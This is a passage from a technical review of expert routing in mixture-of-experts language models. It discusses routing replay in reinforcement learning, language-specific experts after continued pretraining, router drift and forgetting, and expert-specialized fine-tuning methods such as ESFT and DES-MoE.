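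| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

At the end of training, 88.8% of the routing decisions that R2 replayed matched what the current router would have selected, compared with 91.3% to 92.2% for PR². Such a small improvement in matching seems unlikely to explain gains of 8 to 13 points over R2, so the predictor may help in some other way, perhaps by varying the routes used during training. The gains over R2 were much smaller on other models, at 1.2 to 3.4 points for Moonlight and less than one point for OLMoE.

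Jin and colleagues remove answers from training instead of changing routes. For each answer, their method, Router Drift Control (RDC), computes the total variation distance between the expert loads in the inference and training engines, averaged over layers. It discards the 8% of answers with the highest distance among those of similar length, and trains on the rest using the experts that the current router selects. Because the distance compares only expert loads, it does not detect when tokens within an answer swap experts.

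They combined RDC with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which weights each token by the ratio between the two engines' probabilities, up to a cap. They started from the released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already been post-trained. The table averages each method's best scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. In the asynchronous setting, the model keeps writing answers while training runs, so an answer can come from a version of the model that is several updates old.

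| Setting | GRPO | With R3 | With TIS | With TIS and RDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Asynchronous | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

RDC did not improve scores when the answers were fresh, but it raised them by more than five points when the answers were stale. The comparison with R3 is less fair, because Jin and colleagues did not combine R3 with TIS. R3 also did not help on AIME with one update per batch, as Zheng, Lin and colleagues had found. Discarding answers might introduce its own bias if routing drifts more on some kinds of problem than on others, but the experiments don't test this.

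### What developers do

Developers have not settled on one approach. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes "Keep Routing", which, like R3, records which experts the model uses while writing an answer and makes it use the same ones during training. DeepSeek has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324 and calls it crucial for stability. *T1* (2026) also uses R3, to train an agent that works in a computer terminal, and leaves the router trainable. The Qwen team trained its mid-2025 Qwen3 models using GSPO without replay.

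*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports freezing the router throughout reinforcement learning. In a comparison run with a trainable router, the expert loads in layer 9 became far more uneven within 20 steps.

| Expert loads in layer 9 | Start | Trainable router, step 20 | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.78 | 2.0 | about 0.7 |
| Busiest expert's load divided by mean | 6 | 16 | about 5.5 |
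| Experts with under a tenth of the mean load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

The MiMo team then restored the router's original weights in the step-20 model and left everything else as trained. The loads returned almost to their starting balance, so changes in the router's weights had caused the imbalance. Benchmark scores did not change. In the merged models studied by Wang, Gu and colleagues, changes in the router's inputs accounted for most of the routing change, so which cause matters more evidently depends on how the weights were changed. The MiMo result covers only expert loads in one layer, though.

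Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue against freezing the router because it may not suit the new objective. In their tests, neither freezing nor two forms of replay made training stable enough. But their model had only 385 million parameters and selected one of eight experts, so any change of expert replaced the whole routed output. The MiMo team trained a much larger model with a frozen router, and it improved normally on benchmarks. That is better evidence about current practice, but it doesn't show whether a trainable router with stable loads would eventually do better.

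### Change per update is not distance from the base model

A 10% change per update is weak evidence of how far routing ends up from where it started. If the router keeps switching between the same near-tied experts, overlap with the starting model could stay near 90% indefinitely. If each update instead permanently replaced a random 10% of the selections, overlap would fall to about 12% after 20 updates. For a model that selects eight of 128 experts with even loads, the overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

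Routing can still drift from the base model's with replay, which fixes expert selection only while the model trains on one batch. The routes for the next batch come from the updated model, so small changes can add up over a run even if every batch replays its routes perfectly. Reinforcement learning also usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, so the total change in routing during this stage would exclude any change from SFT.

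The closest available measurements of cumulative change are of expert loads. The MiMo comparison covers 20 steps from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) compares Qwen3-30B-A3B's loads on maths benchmarks before and after several kinds of training. Every kind concentrated tokens on fewer experts, reinforcement learning most of all. The paper's own method, a form of distillation, left 0.44% of the model's 6,144 experts unused, while the other methods left several times as many. Neither paper reports the top-k overlap with the pretrained base model, so the share of tokens that kept their original experts through reinforcement learning is still unknown for both models.

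## Routing after adaptation to a new domain or language

Post-training mostly changes how a model answers in languages and subjects that it already handles. Continued pretraining on a language that was rare in the original data instead gives the router many tokens of a kind it was rarely trained on.

### Hebrew and English experts

Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, compared how two base models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, route Hebrew and English before and after further training. Both have 128 routed experts per MoE layer. Nemotron has 23 MoE layers and uses Mamba-2 layers, which carry information along the text in a running state, in place of most attention layers. Both models went through continued pretraining on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, and a second copy of Nemotron went through SFT instead.

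The team measured routing on 1,300 parallel passages from TED talks and a translation benchmark, so the Hebrew and English text covered the same topics. In the last layers of both base models, Hebrew tokens went to a much narrower set of experts than English tokens. After continued pretraining, Hebrew tokens were spread more evenly across experts than English tokens in most layers of both models, although Hebrew routing stayed somewhat concentrated in Qwen3's last layers.

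To classify individual experts, Bar Joseph and colleagues defined a language-specificity index (LSI):

$$\text{LSI}=\frac{p_H-p_E}{p_H+p_E}$$

Here p_H and p_E are the average probabilities that the router gives the expert on Hebrew and on English tokens. The index runs from −1 to 1. They called an expert Hebrew-specific above 0.1, English-specific below −0.1, and shared in between. These cutoffs are low, since at an LSI of 0.1 the expert's average probability is only 22% higher for Hebrew than for English.

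| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, continued pretraining | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, SFT | 2 | 3 | 123 |
| Nemotron, continued pretraining | 0 | 1 | 127 |

In Qwen3, the English-specific group shrank by 25 experts, while the Hebrew-specific group shrank by only six, from 28 to 22. The result was similar in a version of Qwen3 that another team had pretrained further on Japanese, where the English-specific experts fell from 36 to 20 and the Japanese-specific ones from 25 to 23. The main change was probably that the less familiar language began to use experts that had favoured English. The counts don't show whether the 22 remaining Hebrew-specific experts were among the original 28.

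### What 127 shared experts means

The 127 is less extreme than it looks because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the LSI over all layers for each expert number, so Nemotron's 128 scores cover 2,944 separate experts. Experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. If expert 27 has an LSI of 0.8 in one layer and −0.8 in the next, the two average to zero, which helps make "expert 27" look shared.

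Another of their measurements suggests that many individual experts still preferred one language. They calculated the cosine similarity between Hebrew and English expert use in each layer, then averaged it over layers. In Nemotron it rose from 0.818 to 0.957 with continued pretraining. If D is the average squared LSI within a layer, weighted towards the busiest experts, and the preferences for the two languages roughly cancel, then

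$$\text{similarity}\approx\frac{1-D}{1+D}$$

A similarity of 0.957 gives a D of 0.022, or a typical LSI of about 0.15 in either direction, which is outside the range for a shared expert. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for the base model, so training seems to have halved the typical preference. Averaging 23 unrelated scores of about 0.15 in either direction would shrink them to about 0.03, so nearly every expert number would look shared.

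This estimate is rough. It predicts about 11 language-specific experts for the Qwen3 base model, far below the 72 in the table. Either the scores in that model are not independent across layers, or the averaging differed from the study's description.

The index is also relative, so an expert can lose the label "Hebrew expert" even if its handling of Hebrew doesn't change. Suppose an expert's average probability is 0.012 for Hebrew and 0.008 for English, which gives an LSI of 0.2. If training raises the English probability to 0.011 and leaves the Hebrew one unchanged, the LSI falls to 0.04. The expert is now labeled "shared", yet it may process exactly the same Hebrew tokens in the same way as before. An expert can also keep its label while receiving an entirely different set of Hebrew tokens. Anyone who relies on these labels would have to derive them again after adaptation, and even the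 new labels would describe only where tokens go.

### Load balancing and the data mix

The load-balancing loss and the data mix probably both contributed to the shift towards shared experts. Suppose one expert receives half of all Hebrew tokens. If Hebrew makes up 0.1% of the original pretraining text, those tokens add 0.05 percentage points to the expert's load, and the balancing loss barely changes. If Hebrew makes up 60% of the adaptation text, they add 30 points, and the loss pushes many of them towards other experts.

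Bar Joseph and colleagues tried three weights for the balancing loss. Training became unstable at 0.02. At zero, the expert assignments stayed closer to the base model's, which they regarded as weaker adaptation, so they chose 0.002. The run without the loss is the best evidence that balancing caused part of the change in routing, but they give no numbers for the difference, so its size is hard to judge.

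Balanced loads don't require shared experts, though. With a 60/40 mix, 77 experts could process only Hebrew and 51 only English, and the total loads would be almost equal. The loss works against language-specific experts if it balances loads within each document, which is usually in one language, but not if it balances them over a large mixed batch. The mix may also affect routing, because frequent Hebrew text trains more experts to predict Hebrew. Separating the effect of the mix from that of the loss would take further runs with the same loss and different mixes.

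It is also unclear whether sharing experts helps the model. Bar Joseph and colleagues link it to better Hebrew scores, and Nemotron's average over six tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0 with continued pretraining. But almost all of the gain came from one test, Israeli trivia, where the score rose from 58.1 to 72.1. Training on more Hebrew text would teach a model facts about Israel regardless of how it routed the tokens. Qwen3's average rose by less than a point, and its trivia score fell.

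### Seven languages in OLMoE

Khandelwal and colleagues continued pretraining OLMoE's base model on 35 billion tokens drawn equally from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. Its experts came to specialize by language, as the researchers had predicted, but only in the final layers.

The base model routed the six other languages to a narrower range of experts than English, especially in the middle and later layers, and the six largely shared the same experts. Further training spread these languages over more experts, though still not as widely as English. To compare the languages, Khandelwal and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their average routing probabilities in each layer. Over training, the average divergence fell slightly in the first layer, stayed about the same in the middle, and rose mainly in the last layers.

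The rise in the last layers could be consistent with the convergence in the Hebrew study because the two results cover different language pairs. Bar Joseph and colleagues compared each language only with English, while an average over seven languages covers 21 pairs, 15 of which don't include English. Arabic and Finnish, for example, can move apart even as both move closer to English. Khandelwal and colleagues did find that English became less distinct in the final layer, though it still stood out.

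Much of what looks like language specialization may come from shared tokens. In the final layer, language pairs with more tokens in common had more similar routing, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had very similar routing. Routing differed more between English and Dutch, which belong to the same family but share only about 9% of their tokens. Similarity in grammar, sound, family and geography all predicted routing less well than token overlap did. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that OpenMoE routed mostly by token identity, and it suggests that a "Hindi expert" may specialize in the tokens that make up Hindi words.

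Tokenization might also explain part of the narrow routing in the base models. If routing follows token identity, a language that the tokenizer breaks into a few frequent fragments would use few experts, no matter how much of that language the model had seen. Tokenization can't explain why expert use later spread out, because the tokenizer stayed the same. Load balancing could explain some of the spread, because Khandelwal and colleagues kept the load-balancing loss at OLMoE's original weight of 0.01 while raising the share of non-English text to six-sevenths.

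### Moving other languages towards English routing

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately change cross-language routing in *RA-MoE*. They noticed that a model tends to do worse on the same tasks in languages whose middle-layer routing differs more from that of English. Their method penalizes that difference during SFT.

1. The model answers each training question in English and in the target language. The method picks out the questions that it gets right in English and wrong in the other language.
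2. It finds the longest run of neighbouring layers in which the two languages' routing is relatively similar, usually in the middle of the model. In each of those layers, it selects up to eight "task experts" whose average routing probability is higher on correct English answers than on general English text.
3. During SFT in the target language, the penalty pulls the routing on the selected questions towards the stored English routing.

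For one question and one layer, let q_e be the router's average probability for expert e over the answer. The method keeps the probabilities of the task experts and combines all the others into one number:

$$\mathbf{r}=\Big[(q_e)_{e\in\text{task}},\;1-\sum_{e\in\text{task}}q_e\Big]$$

The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbf{r}^{\text{en}}\,\|\,\mathbf{r}^{\text{target}})\big]$$

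The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over the selected questions and layers. Deng and colleagues set λ to 1.

The divergence is the sum of two parts, one from the total probability given to the task experts and one from how that probability is divided among them. Suppose the router gives two task experts probabilities of 0.12 and 0.06 on English text, and 0.05 each on Bengali text. The divergence is 0.040, of which 0.029 comes from the lower total on Bengali (0.10 instead of 0.18) and 0.010 from dividing it evenly instead of two to one.

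Deng and colleagues tested the method on school-level maths, logic and general knowledge in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish. They also tested routing steering, an existing method that favours English-aligned experts at inference without changing the model's weights. The table gives average accuracy over the 18 combinations of task and language.

| Model | No training | Routing steering | SFT | RA-MoE |
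|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE (SFT version) | 26.9 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.3 | 42.4 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (chat version) | 46.1 | 46.4 | 48.7 | 51.4 |

RA-MoE beat SFT in 53 of 54 settings and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.4 points. In tests on Qwen1.5-MoE, plain SFT brought the other languages' routing only modestly closer to English routing, and RA-MoE closed much more of the gap. The gains depended on which layers RA-MoE aligned. For maths in Bengali, Arabic and Spanish, it gained 2.8 to 3.4 points over SFT, but only 0 to 0.7 when it aligned every layer.

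It is less certain that the new routing caused the gains. Deng and colleagues trained only LoRA additions to the experts and froze everything else, including the routers and attention, so routing could change only through the hidden states, as it does when a balancing loss is used with a frozen router. To make a fixed router treat Bengali more like English, the earlier experts have to make the Bengali hidden states more like the English ones, which could improve the answers regardless of which experts run next. Steering, which changes the routing directly, added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. But steering didn't train the experts on the tokens it newly sent them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new routing caused the gains.

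Deng and colleagues also found that the middle-layer experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite are more specific to the task than to the language. English, Chinese and Spanish shared about five of their eight task experts for maths, while maths and general knowledge in English shared fewer than one, about the number expected by chance. Some of the overlap between languages may come from digits and equations, which look the same in all three.

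### Forgetting and the router

Adapting OLMoE to seven languages lowered its English accuracy on Belebele, a four-choice reading test, from 59% to 39%, while the gains in the other languages were at most about five points. On a simpler grammar test, English accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. One possible cause is that the router no longer sends English tokens to the experts that learned to process them during pretraining. *LEGO*, a method that adds experts for each new domain, is based on the premise that training on a new domain overwrites the routers.

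Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, looked for such damage in a larger controlled experiment. They trained four MoE models, each with two billion parameters, about 500 million of them active, and a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. Two of the MoE models had 31 small routed experts per layer, three of them active, plus a shared expert. The other two had eight large experts per layer, one of them active. In each pair, one model used a balancing penalty and the other used Sinkhorn balancing, an algorithm that treats routing as the problem of distributing a batch of tokens evenly over the experts.

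The team first trained all five models on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens in a second phase focused on either German or code. To limit forgetting, they replayed English text for 40% of the German phase and 30% of the code phase. For comparison, they trained some models from scratch on both corpora together, which took three times as much compute as the second phase alone.

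The table shows average accuracy on English benchmarks for the dense model and the best MoE design.

| Second corpus | Model | Continued pretraining | Trained from scratch on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Dense | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| German | MoE | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| Code | Dense | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| Code | MoE | 53.7 | 54.8 |

After adaptation to German, the MoE model fell short of full retraining by hardly more than the dense model did. After adaptation to code, it fell short by 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the dense model, so MoE models may lose slightly more in that case. This difference is far too small to suggest that the routers had stopped working for English.

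Thérien and colleagues measured the maximum routing imbalance, the load of the busiest expert in a layer. They report that MoE models were also surprisingly robust on this measure with both balancing methods, even without replayed English. Replay still reduced forgetting, as did starting the second phase from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate was lowered at the end of pretraining.

Like other load measures, the maximum load does not detect when tokens swap experts. The results therefore show that a router can stay balanced and useful through a large change of data, but its routing may still have drifted considerably. English reading suffered much more in the OLMoE adaptation, but the reason is unclear because that adaptation had a much smaller training budget and a lower share of English, among other differences.

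### Retraining only the router

A drop in performance on old material could come from routing drift, expert drift or both. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test to separate the two causes in multimodal continual instruction tuning, where a model that handles images and text learns tasks one after another.

The base model was LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a dense model. A router and several small LoRA modules, which serve as the experts, were added to its feed-forward layers. The router weights each expert's output, and the layer adds the weighted outputs to the output of the original network, which stays frozen.

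The model learned eight tasks in sequence, beginning with ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Xie and colleagues saved the router and experts after each task. Running the ScienceQA test questions through the later routers showed that the weights on the experts moved steadily further from those after the first task, which is routing drift. To test for expert drift, they did the following:

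1. Take the experts as they were after a later task and freeze them.
2. Retrain only the router on the ScienceQA training questions.
3. Measure accuracy on the ScienceQA test questions.

If a new router restored accuracy to its original level, the experts would still have everything the task needs, and the routing would be at fault. In the experiment, some accuracy was still missing after every later task. The shortfall grew over the sequence, with sharp drops in accuracy after the second and fifth tasks. This remaining loss shows that the experts had changed in ways a new router couldn't undo.

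However, part of this expert drift may have been a change in answer formatting, which is much less serious than a loss of scientific knowledge. ScienceQA expects a capital letter such as "A", while the second task, TextVQA, has mostly lowercase answers. After training on TextVQA, the baseline system without router retraining still gave some ScienceQA answers with the right content, but 70.6% of these were marked wrong only because they were in lowercase. Accuracy recovered after the third task, whose labels often have capitals, and fell again after the fifth, whose labels are mostly lowercase. The drops in the router test also came after the second and fifth tasks.

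Xie and colleagues' remedy, also called SAME, restricts changes to the router and the experts. For the experts, it estimates how much an update ΔW would change an expert's output on inputs from earlier tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2=\text{tr}\big(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^{\top}\big)$$

C is a running average of xxᵀ over those inputs x, so the method doesn't need to store the old data. The method shrinks updates that would strongly change the output on familiar inputs. It also freezes experts that mattered for earlier tasks but contribute little to the current one.

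On the eight tasks, average final accuracy was 50.6 for the baseline, 61.3 with the router restrictions, 65.9 when the experts were restricted too, and 66.8 with freezing. The router restrictions gave the largest gain, which may mean that routing drift does more damage than expert drift. However, the baseline scores came from another group's publication, so part of that gain may come from differences in set-up. On a second benchmark, where Xie and colleagues ran every method themselves, the full method beat the same kind of baseline by only 2.1 points. *PASs-MoE* (2026) also adds LoRA experts and improves on a similar baseline by weighting each expert according to how its own low-rank weights respond to the input.

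Pretrained experts might drift less. The experts in SAME started untrained and learned only from short tasks, so the next task could easily overwrite what they had learned, whereas the experts in OLMoE learned from trillions of tokens. Researchers could still run the same test on the seven-language OLMoE by freezing its experts, retraining only its routers on English text, and measuring how much of the lost 20 points on Belebele came back.

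## Expert-specialized fine-tuning

Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT) in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024). Khandelwal and colleagues later used the same idea more narrowly when they adapted OLMoE by training only the experts that favoured a language.

Expert-specialized fine-tuning came from a measurement on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routers select six of 64 experts per token. Researchers took two separate samples of text from each of six tasks and found the six most relevant experts in each layer for each sample. Samples from the same task shared nearly all six experts, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

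### Choosing the experts

ESFT has four steps.

1. Sample 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens from the task's training data, or about 131,000 tokens.
2. Run them through the model and give each routed expert in each layer a relevance score.
3. In each layer, take the experts with the highest scores until their scores add up to a threshold p.
4. Train only these experts on the task. The other routed experts, the shared experts, the routers, the attention and the embeddings stay frozen.

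Tokens can still go to any expert, trained or frozen.

There are two ways to score an expert. The average gate score (ESFT-Gate) is its mean routing weight, and the token selection ratio (ESFT-Token) is its share of all expert selections:

$$\text{Gate}_i=\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t=1}^{L_j} g_i(j,t),\qquad \text{Token}_i=\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t=1}^{L_j}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{g_i(j,t)>0\}}{k}$$

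N_s is the number of sampled sequences, and L_j is the length of sequence j. g_i(j,t) is the routing weight of expert i for token t of sequence j, which is zero if the router did not select the expert.

Suppose a layer with four experts and k = 2 processes four tokens, with these routing weights:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
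| Token B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Token C | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Token D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Average gate score** | 0.400 | 0.138 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| **Token selection ratio** | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With a threshold of 0.5, ESFT-Gate trains experts 1 and 3, whose scores add up to 0.575. ESFT-Token trains experts 1 and 2, whose scores add up to 0.75. The choices differ because expert 2 runs often but with little weight, while expert 3 runs once with a large weight.

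The same threshold is a larger share of the total for gate scores than for token selection ratios. Token selection ratios in a layer add up to 1, while gate scores add up to the average total weight of the selected experts, which is 0.79 here and could be much lower in a layer with 64 experts. Wang, Chen and colleagues used thresholds of 0.1 for ESFT-Gate and 0.2 for ESFT-Token, and ESFT-Gate trained slightly more parameters despite its lower threshold.

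With a threshold of 0.2, the trained experts account for about a fifth of the selections, or roughly 1.2 of the six experts chosen for each token, so frozen experts do most of the task's processing.

### The 2024 experiment

Wang, Chen and colleagues started from a version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite that they had trained on general alignment data without maths or code. The routing that guided ESFT therefore came from an aligned model, not the base model.

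The researchers fine-tuned the model separately on six tasks: maths, Python code, turning spoken-style commands into structured data (intent recognition), summarizing customer-service calls, predicting legal judgments, and translating Cherokee into English. Depending on the task and the score used to select experts, ESFT trained an average of 2 to 15 of the 66 experts in each layer, counting the two shared experts. The table shows average scores on eight tests of the trained tasks and on seven benchmarks of general ability.

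| Method | Trained tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| ESFT-Token | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| ESFT-Gate | 50.2 | 60.6 |

ESFT came close to full fine-tuning on the tasks and lost less general ability. Its trained parameters took 2.6 to 3.2 GB to store, compared with 28.6 GB for full fine-tuning. LoRA used a low rank of 8 in this comparison, but ESFT also beat LoRA on maths at every LoRA rank up to 512.

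These runs mixed the task data with an equal amount of alignment data to limit forgetting. ESFT's advantage was clearer without the alignment data. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 40.5 on maths and code. After training on only one of the four specialized tasks, models averaged 31.5 with full fine-tuning, 28.1 with LoRA, and 39.7 to 39.8 with ESFT.

### Which parameters matter

To test whether the relevance scores were useful, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen experts instead. The task average fell by 2.8 points for ESFT-Token and 4.4 for ESFT-Gate. Much of the drop came from Cherokee translation, where the scores fell by 13.5 and 20.4 points. On the other seven tests, the average loss was about 1.4 and 2.2 points.

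With random experts, the averages were 46.6 and 45.8, still higher than LoRA's. Much of ESFT's lead over LoRA therefore seems to come from training whole experts, regardless of which ones. Cherokee may be different because its tokens go to very few experts, which a random choice would usually miss.

The team also varied which other parts of the model they trained. In the table, "other shared parts" means the routers, attention and embeddings, and the selected experts are the ones selected with ESFT-Token.

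| Trained parts | Parameters | Trained tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared experts | 0.45 billion | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| Selected experts | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Selected and shared experts | 1.85 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Shared experts and other shared parts | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Selected experts, shared experts and other shared parts | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |

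Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that training shared parameters causes more forgetting. The results fit this conclusion, but the differences are small, and general ability after training varied by a point or more from task to task. Training only the shared experts also worked surprisingly well, while training less than a third as many parameters as ESFT.

They also tested whether ESFT depends on having many small experts. They grouped experts that tended to run for the same tokens, in twos or fours, and gave each group a single averaged routing score. On maths, performance fell faster with ESFT than with full fine-tuning as the groups grew. This only simulates a model with large experts, because the experts had learned to work separately.

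### What ESFT does to routing

ESFT selects which experts to train only once, using routing measured before training. If training moved the task's tokens to other experts, some of the trained experts would no longer process them, and ESFT has no step that repeats the selection.

Even when the routers are frozen, training the experts can change routing from the second MoE layer on, because the experts' new outputs change the inputs to later routers.

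ESFT probably changes routing modestly, since training only the experts shifted expert loads less than training attention did in Wang, Li and Li's LoRA tests. ESFT trains far fewer experts than those tests did, although it can change each one more freely than LoRA can.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report no routing measurements made after training. In a later paper, *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested ESFT as a baseline and measured how far some methods moved the router's probabilities from the base model's. They found large shifts for ordinary SFT but did not discuss ESFT in that analysis.

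Running the original 131,000 tokens through the fine-tuned model and rescoring the experts would show whether ESFT would still choose the same ones. Comparing each token's top-k experts before and after fine-tuning would also reveal whether experts had exchanged tokens in ways that left their scores unchanged.

### Updating the choice during training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, replaced the single selection with one that follows the routing as it changes. Their method, DES-MoE, trains one model on all six tasks together and needs a label for the domain of each example. Training has three phases:

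1. For the first 20% of training, DES-MoE trains the router, attention and other shared parts, and counts how often each domain uses each expert.
2. Until 70%, it trains the router and the experts relevant to the current domain.
3. For the rest of training, it updates only the relevant experts.

DES-MoE treats an expert as relevant to a domain if the router selects it for that domain's tokens at least 60% as often as it selects the domain's most-used expert. In the layer with invented scores, experts 1 and 2 each process three of the four tokens, or 75%, so the cutoff is 45% and only those two are relevant. DES-MoE repeats the count at intervals, giving the newest count 90% of the weight. It makes separate copies of any expert that is relevant to more than one domain.

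The router is a new two-layer network. A training penalty pulls its probabilities towards the original router's and weakens as training goes on. The first layer starts with random weights, so the network has to learn to reproduce the original routing before it can improve on it.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training on the six tasks together:

| Method | Trained tasks | General ability |
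|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6 | 55.5 |
| LoRA | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| ESFT-Token | 46.8 | 58.4 |
| ESFT-Gate | 47.7 | 59.0 |
| DES-MoE | 51.6 | 62.4 |

DES-MoE did better than ESFT on both measures. Li and colleagues attribute ESFT's weaker results to expert choices that no longer fit once the tasks are mixed. But learning six tasks in one model is evidently harder for other reasons too, since full fine-tuning doesn't involve choosing experts and its task average also fell. Compared with the scores Wang, Chen and colleagues report for training one model per task, the average fell by 4.4 points for full fine-tuning and about 2.5 for ESFT.

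It is also unclear how much DES-MoE gains from updating its choice of experts, because it trains the routers and attention for part of the run and can add copies of experts. When Li and colleagues removed the restriction to relevant experts, the task average fell to 47.3, and the overlap between the experts used for law and for code rose from 0.18 to 0.47. But that version had no selection at all, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating. Testing a version that chose experts once after the first phase and kept them would show what updating adds.

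In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave ESFT the adaptive router but kept its fixed choice of experts. The task average fell from 47.2 to 46.8, and general ability fell from 58.6 to 57.3. They also report 37% more errors in routing assignments. These results would be expected if a fixed choice of experts needs stable routing, but the drop on the tasks is too small to be strong evidence.

### Why results differ between models

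The original experiment used only one model. In *DenseMixer*, Yao, Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated it on two other models with the same tasks. They compared ESFT and other baselines with their own method, which runs every expert during training to give the router a better gradient. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method.

The table shows their averages next to the original ones. The DeepSeek average includes an extra maths test, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

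| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Only the router frozen | ESFT-Gate | ESFT-Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 33.6 | 51.0 | not tested | 50.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.1 | 43.8 | 44.6 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| OLMoE | 10.1 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

ESFT achieved 91–95% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 85–88% on Qwen1.5-MoE, but less than half on OLMoE. The shortfall on OLMoE must be mainly because ESFT trains few experts and no attention, since freezing the router explains little of it. When Yao and colleagues froze only the router, OLMoE scored 2.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas with ESFT-Gate it scored 12.8 points lower.

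The shortfall also varied across tasks. On OLMoE, ESFT-Gate nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning on school-level maths (43.1 against 45.9) and equalled it on law. On intent recognition it scored 21.2 against 74.6, a difference that accounts for more than half of the gap in the average.

He, Ding and colleagues also found mixed results for ESFT. Their own method, ExpertCondenser, keeps a few experts active for every token while the router still sets their weights. On commonsense tests, OLMoE averaged 64.4 with ESFT, 68.2 with ordinary SFT and 72.0 with ExpertCondenser. On the same tests, Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 76.7 with ESFT and 76.8 with SFT. On maths, OLMoE scored 0.3 points higher with ESFT than with SFT when the training set was smaller, and 1.5 points lower when it was larger.

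But their ESFT may differ from the original method. They describe it as training the router in the same way as SFT, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues froze the router. They also used the same learning rate for all methods, while in the 2024 experiment it was tuned for each one.

ESFT was also only slightly better than SFT at preventing forgetting in these tests. After training on commonsense questions, OLMoE's average maths score fell from 17.8 to 11.7 with ESFT and to 11.3 with SFT.

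He, Ding and colleagues argue that ESFT neglects useful knowledge in rarely used experts. When they kept only the 48 most used of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the maths average fell from 79.7 to 69.4. This drop shows that the rarely used experts matter. But ESFT freezes those experts without removing them, so they still contribute to the output, and the result doesn't show that they need training.

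A more likely reason for the poor OLMoE results is the starting model. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had already been through alignment training, and both it and Qwen1.5-MoE scored 16.8 on intent recognition before fine-tuning. OLMoE scored 0.2, so it had to learn the required output format almost from scratch, and training a few experts per layer may not have been enough to do that.

OLMoE also lacks shared experts. The other two models have them, and they may let the routed experts specialize more. The number of routed experts probably does not explain the difference, since all three models have 60 to 64 per layer. The threshold could also matter, but Yao and colleagues do not report which one they used.

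Running ESFT on OLMoE's public SFT checkpoint would help separate these explanations. If the intent score came close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, the main problem would be starting from a base model. If the score stayed low, the lack of shared experts would be a more plausible cause.

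## Keeping routing close to the base model

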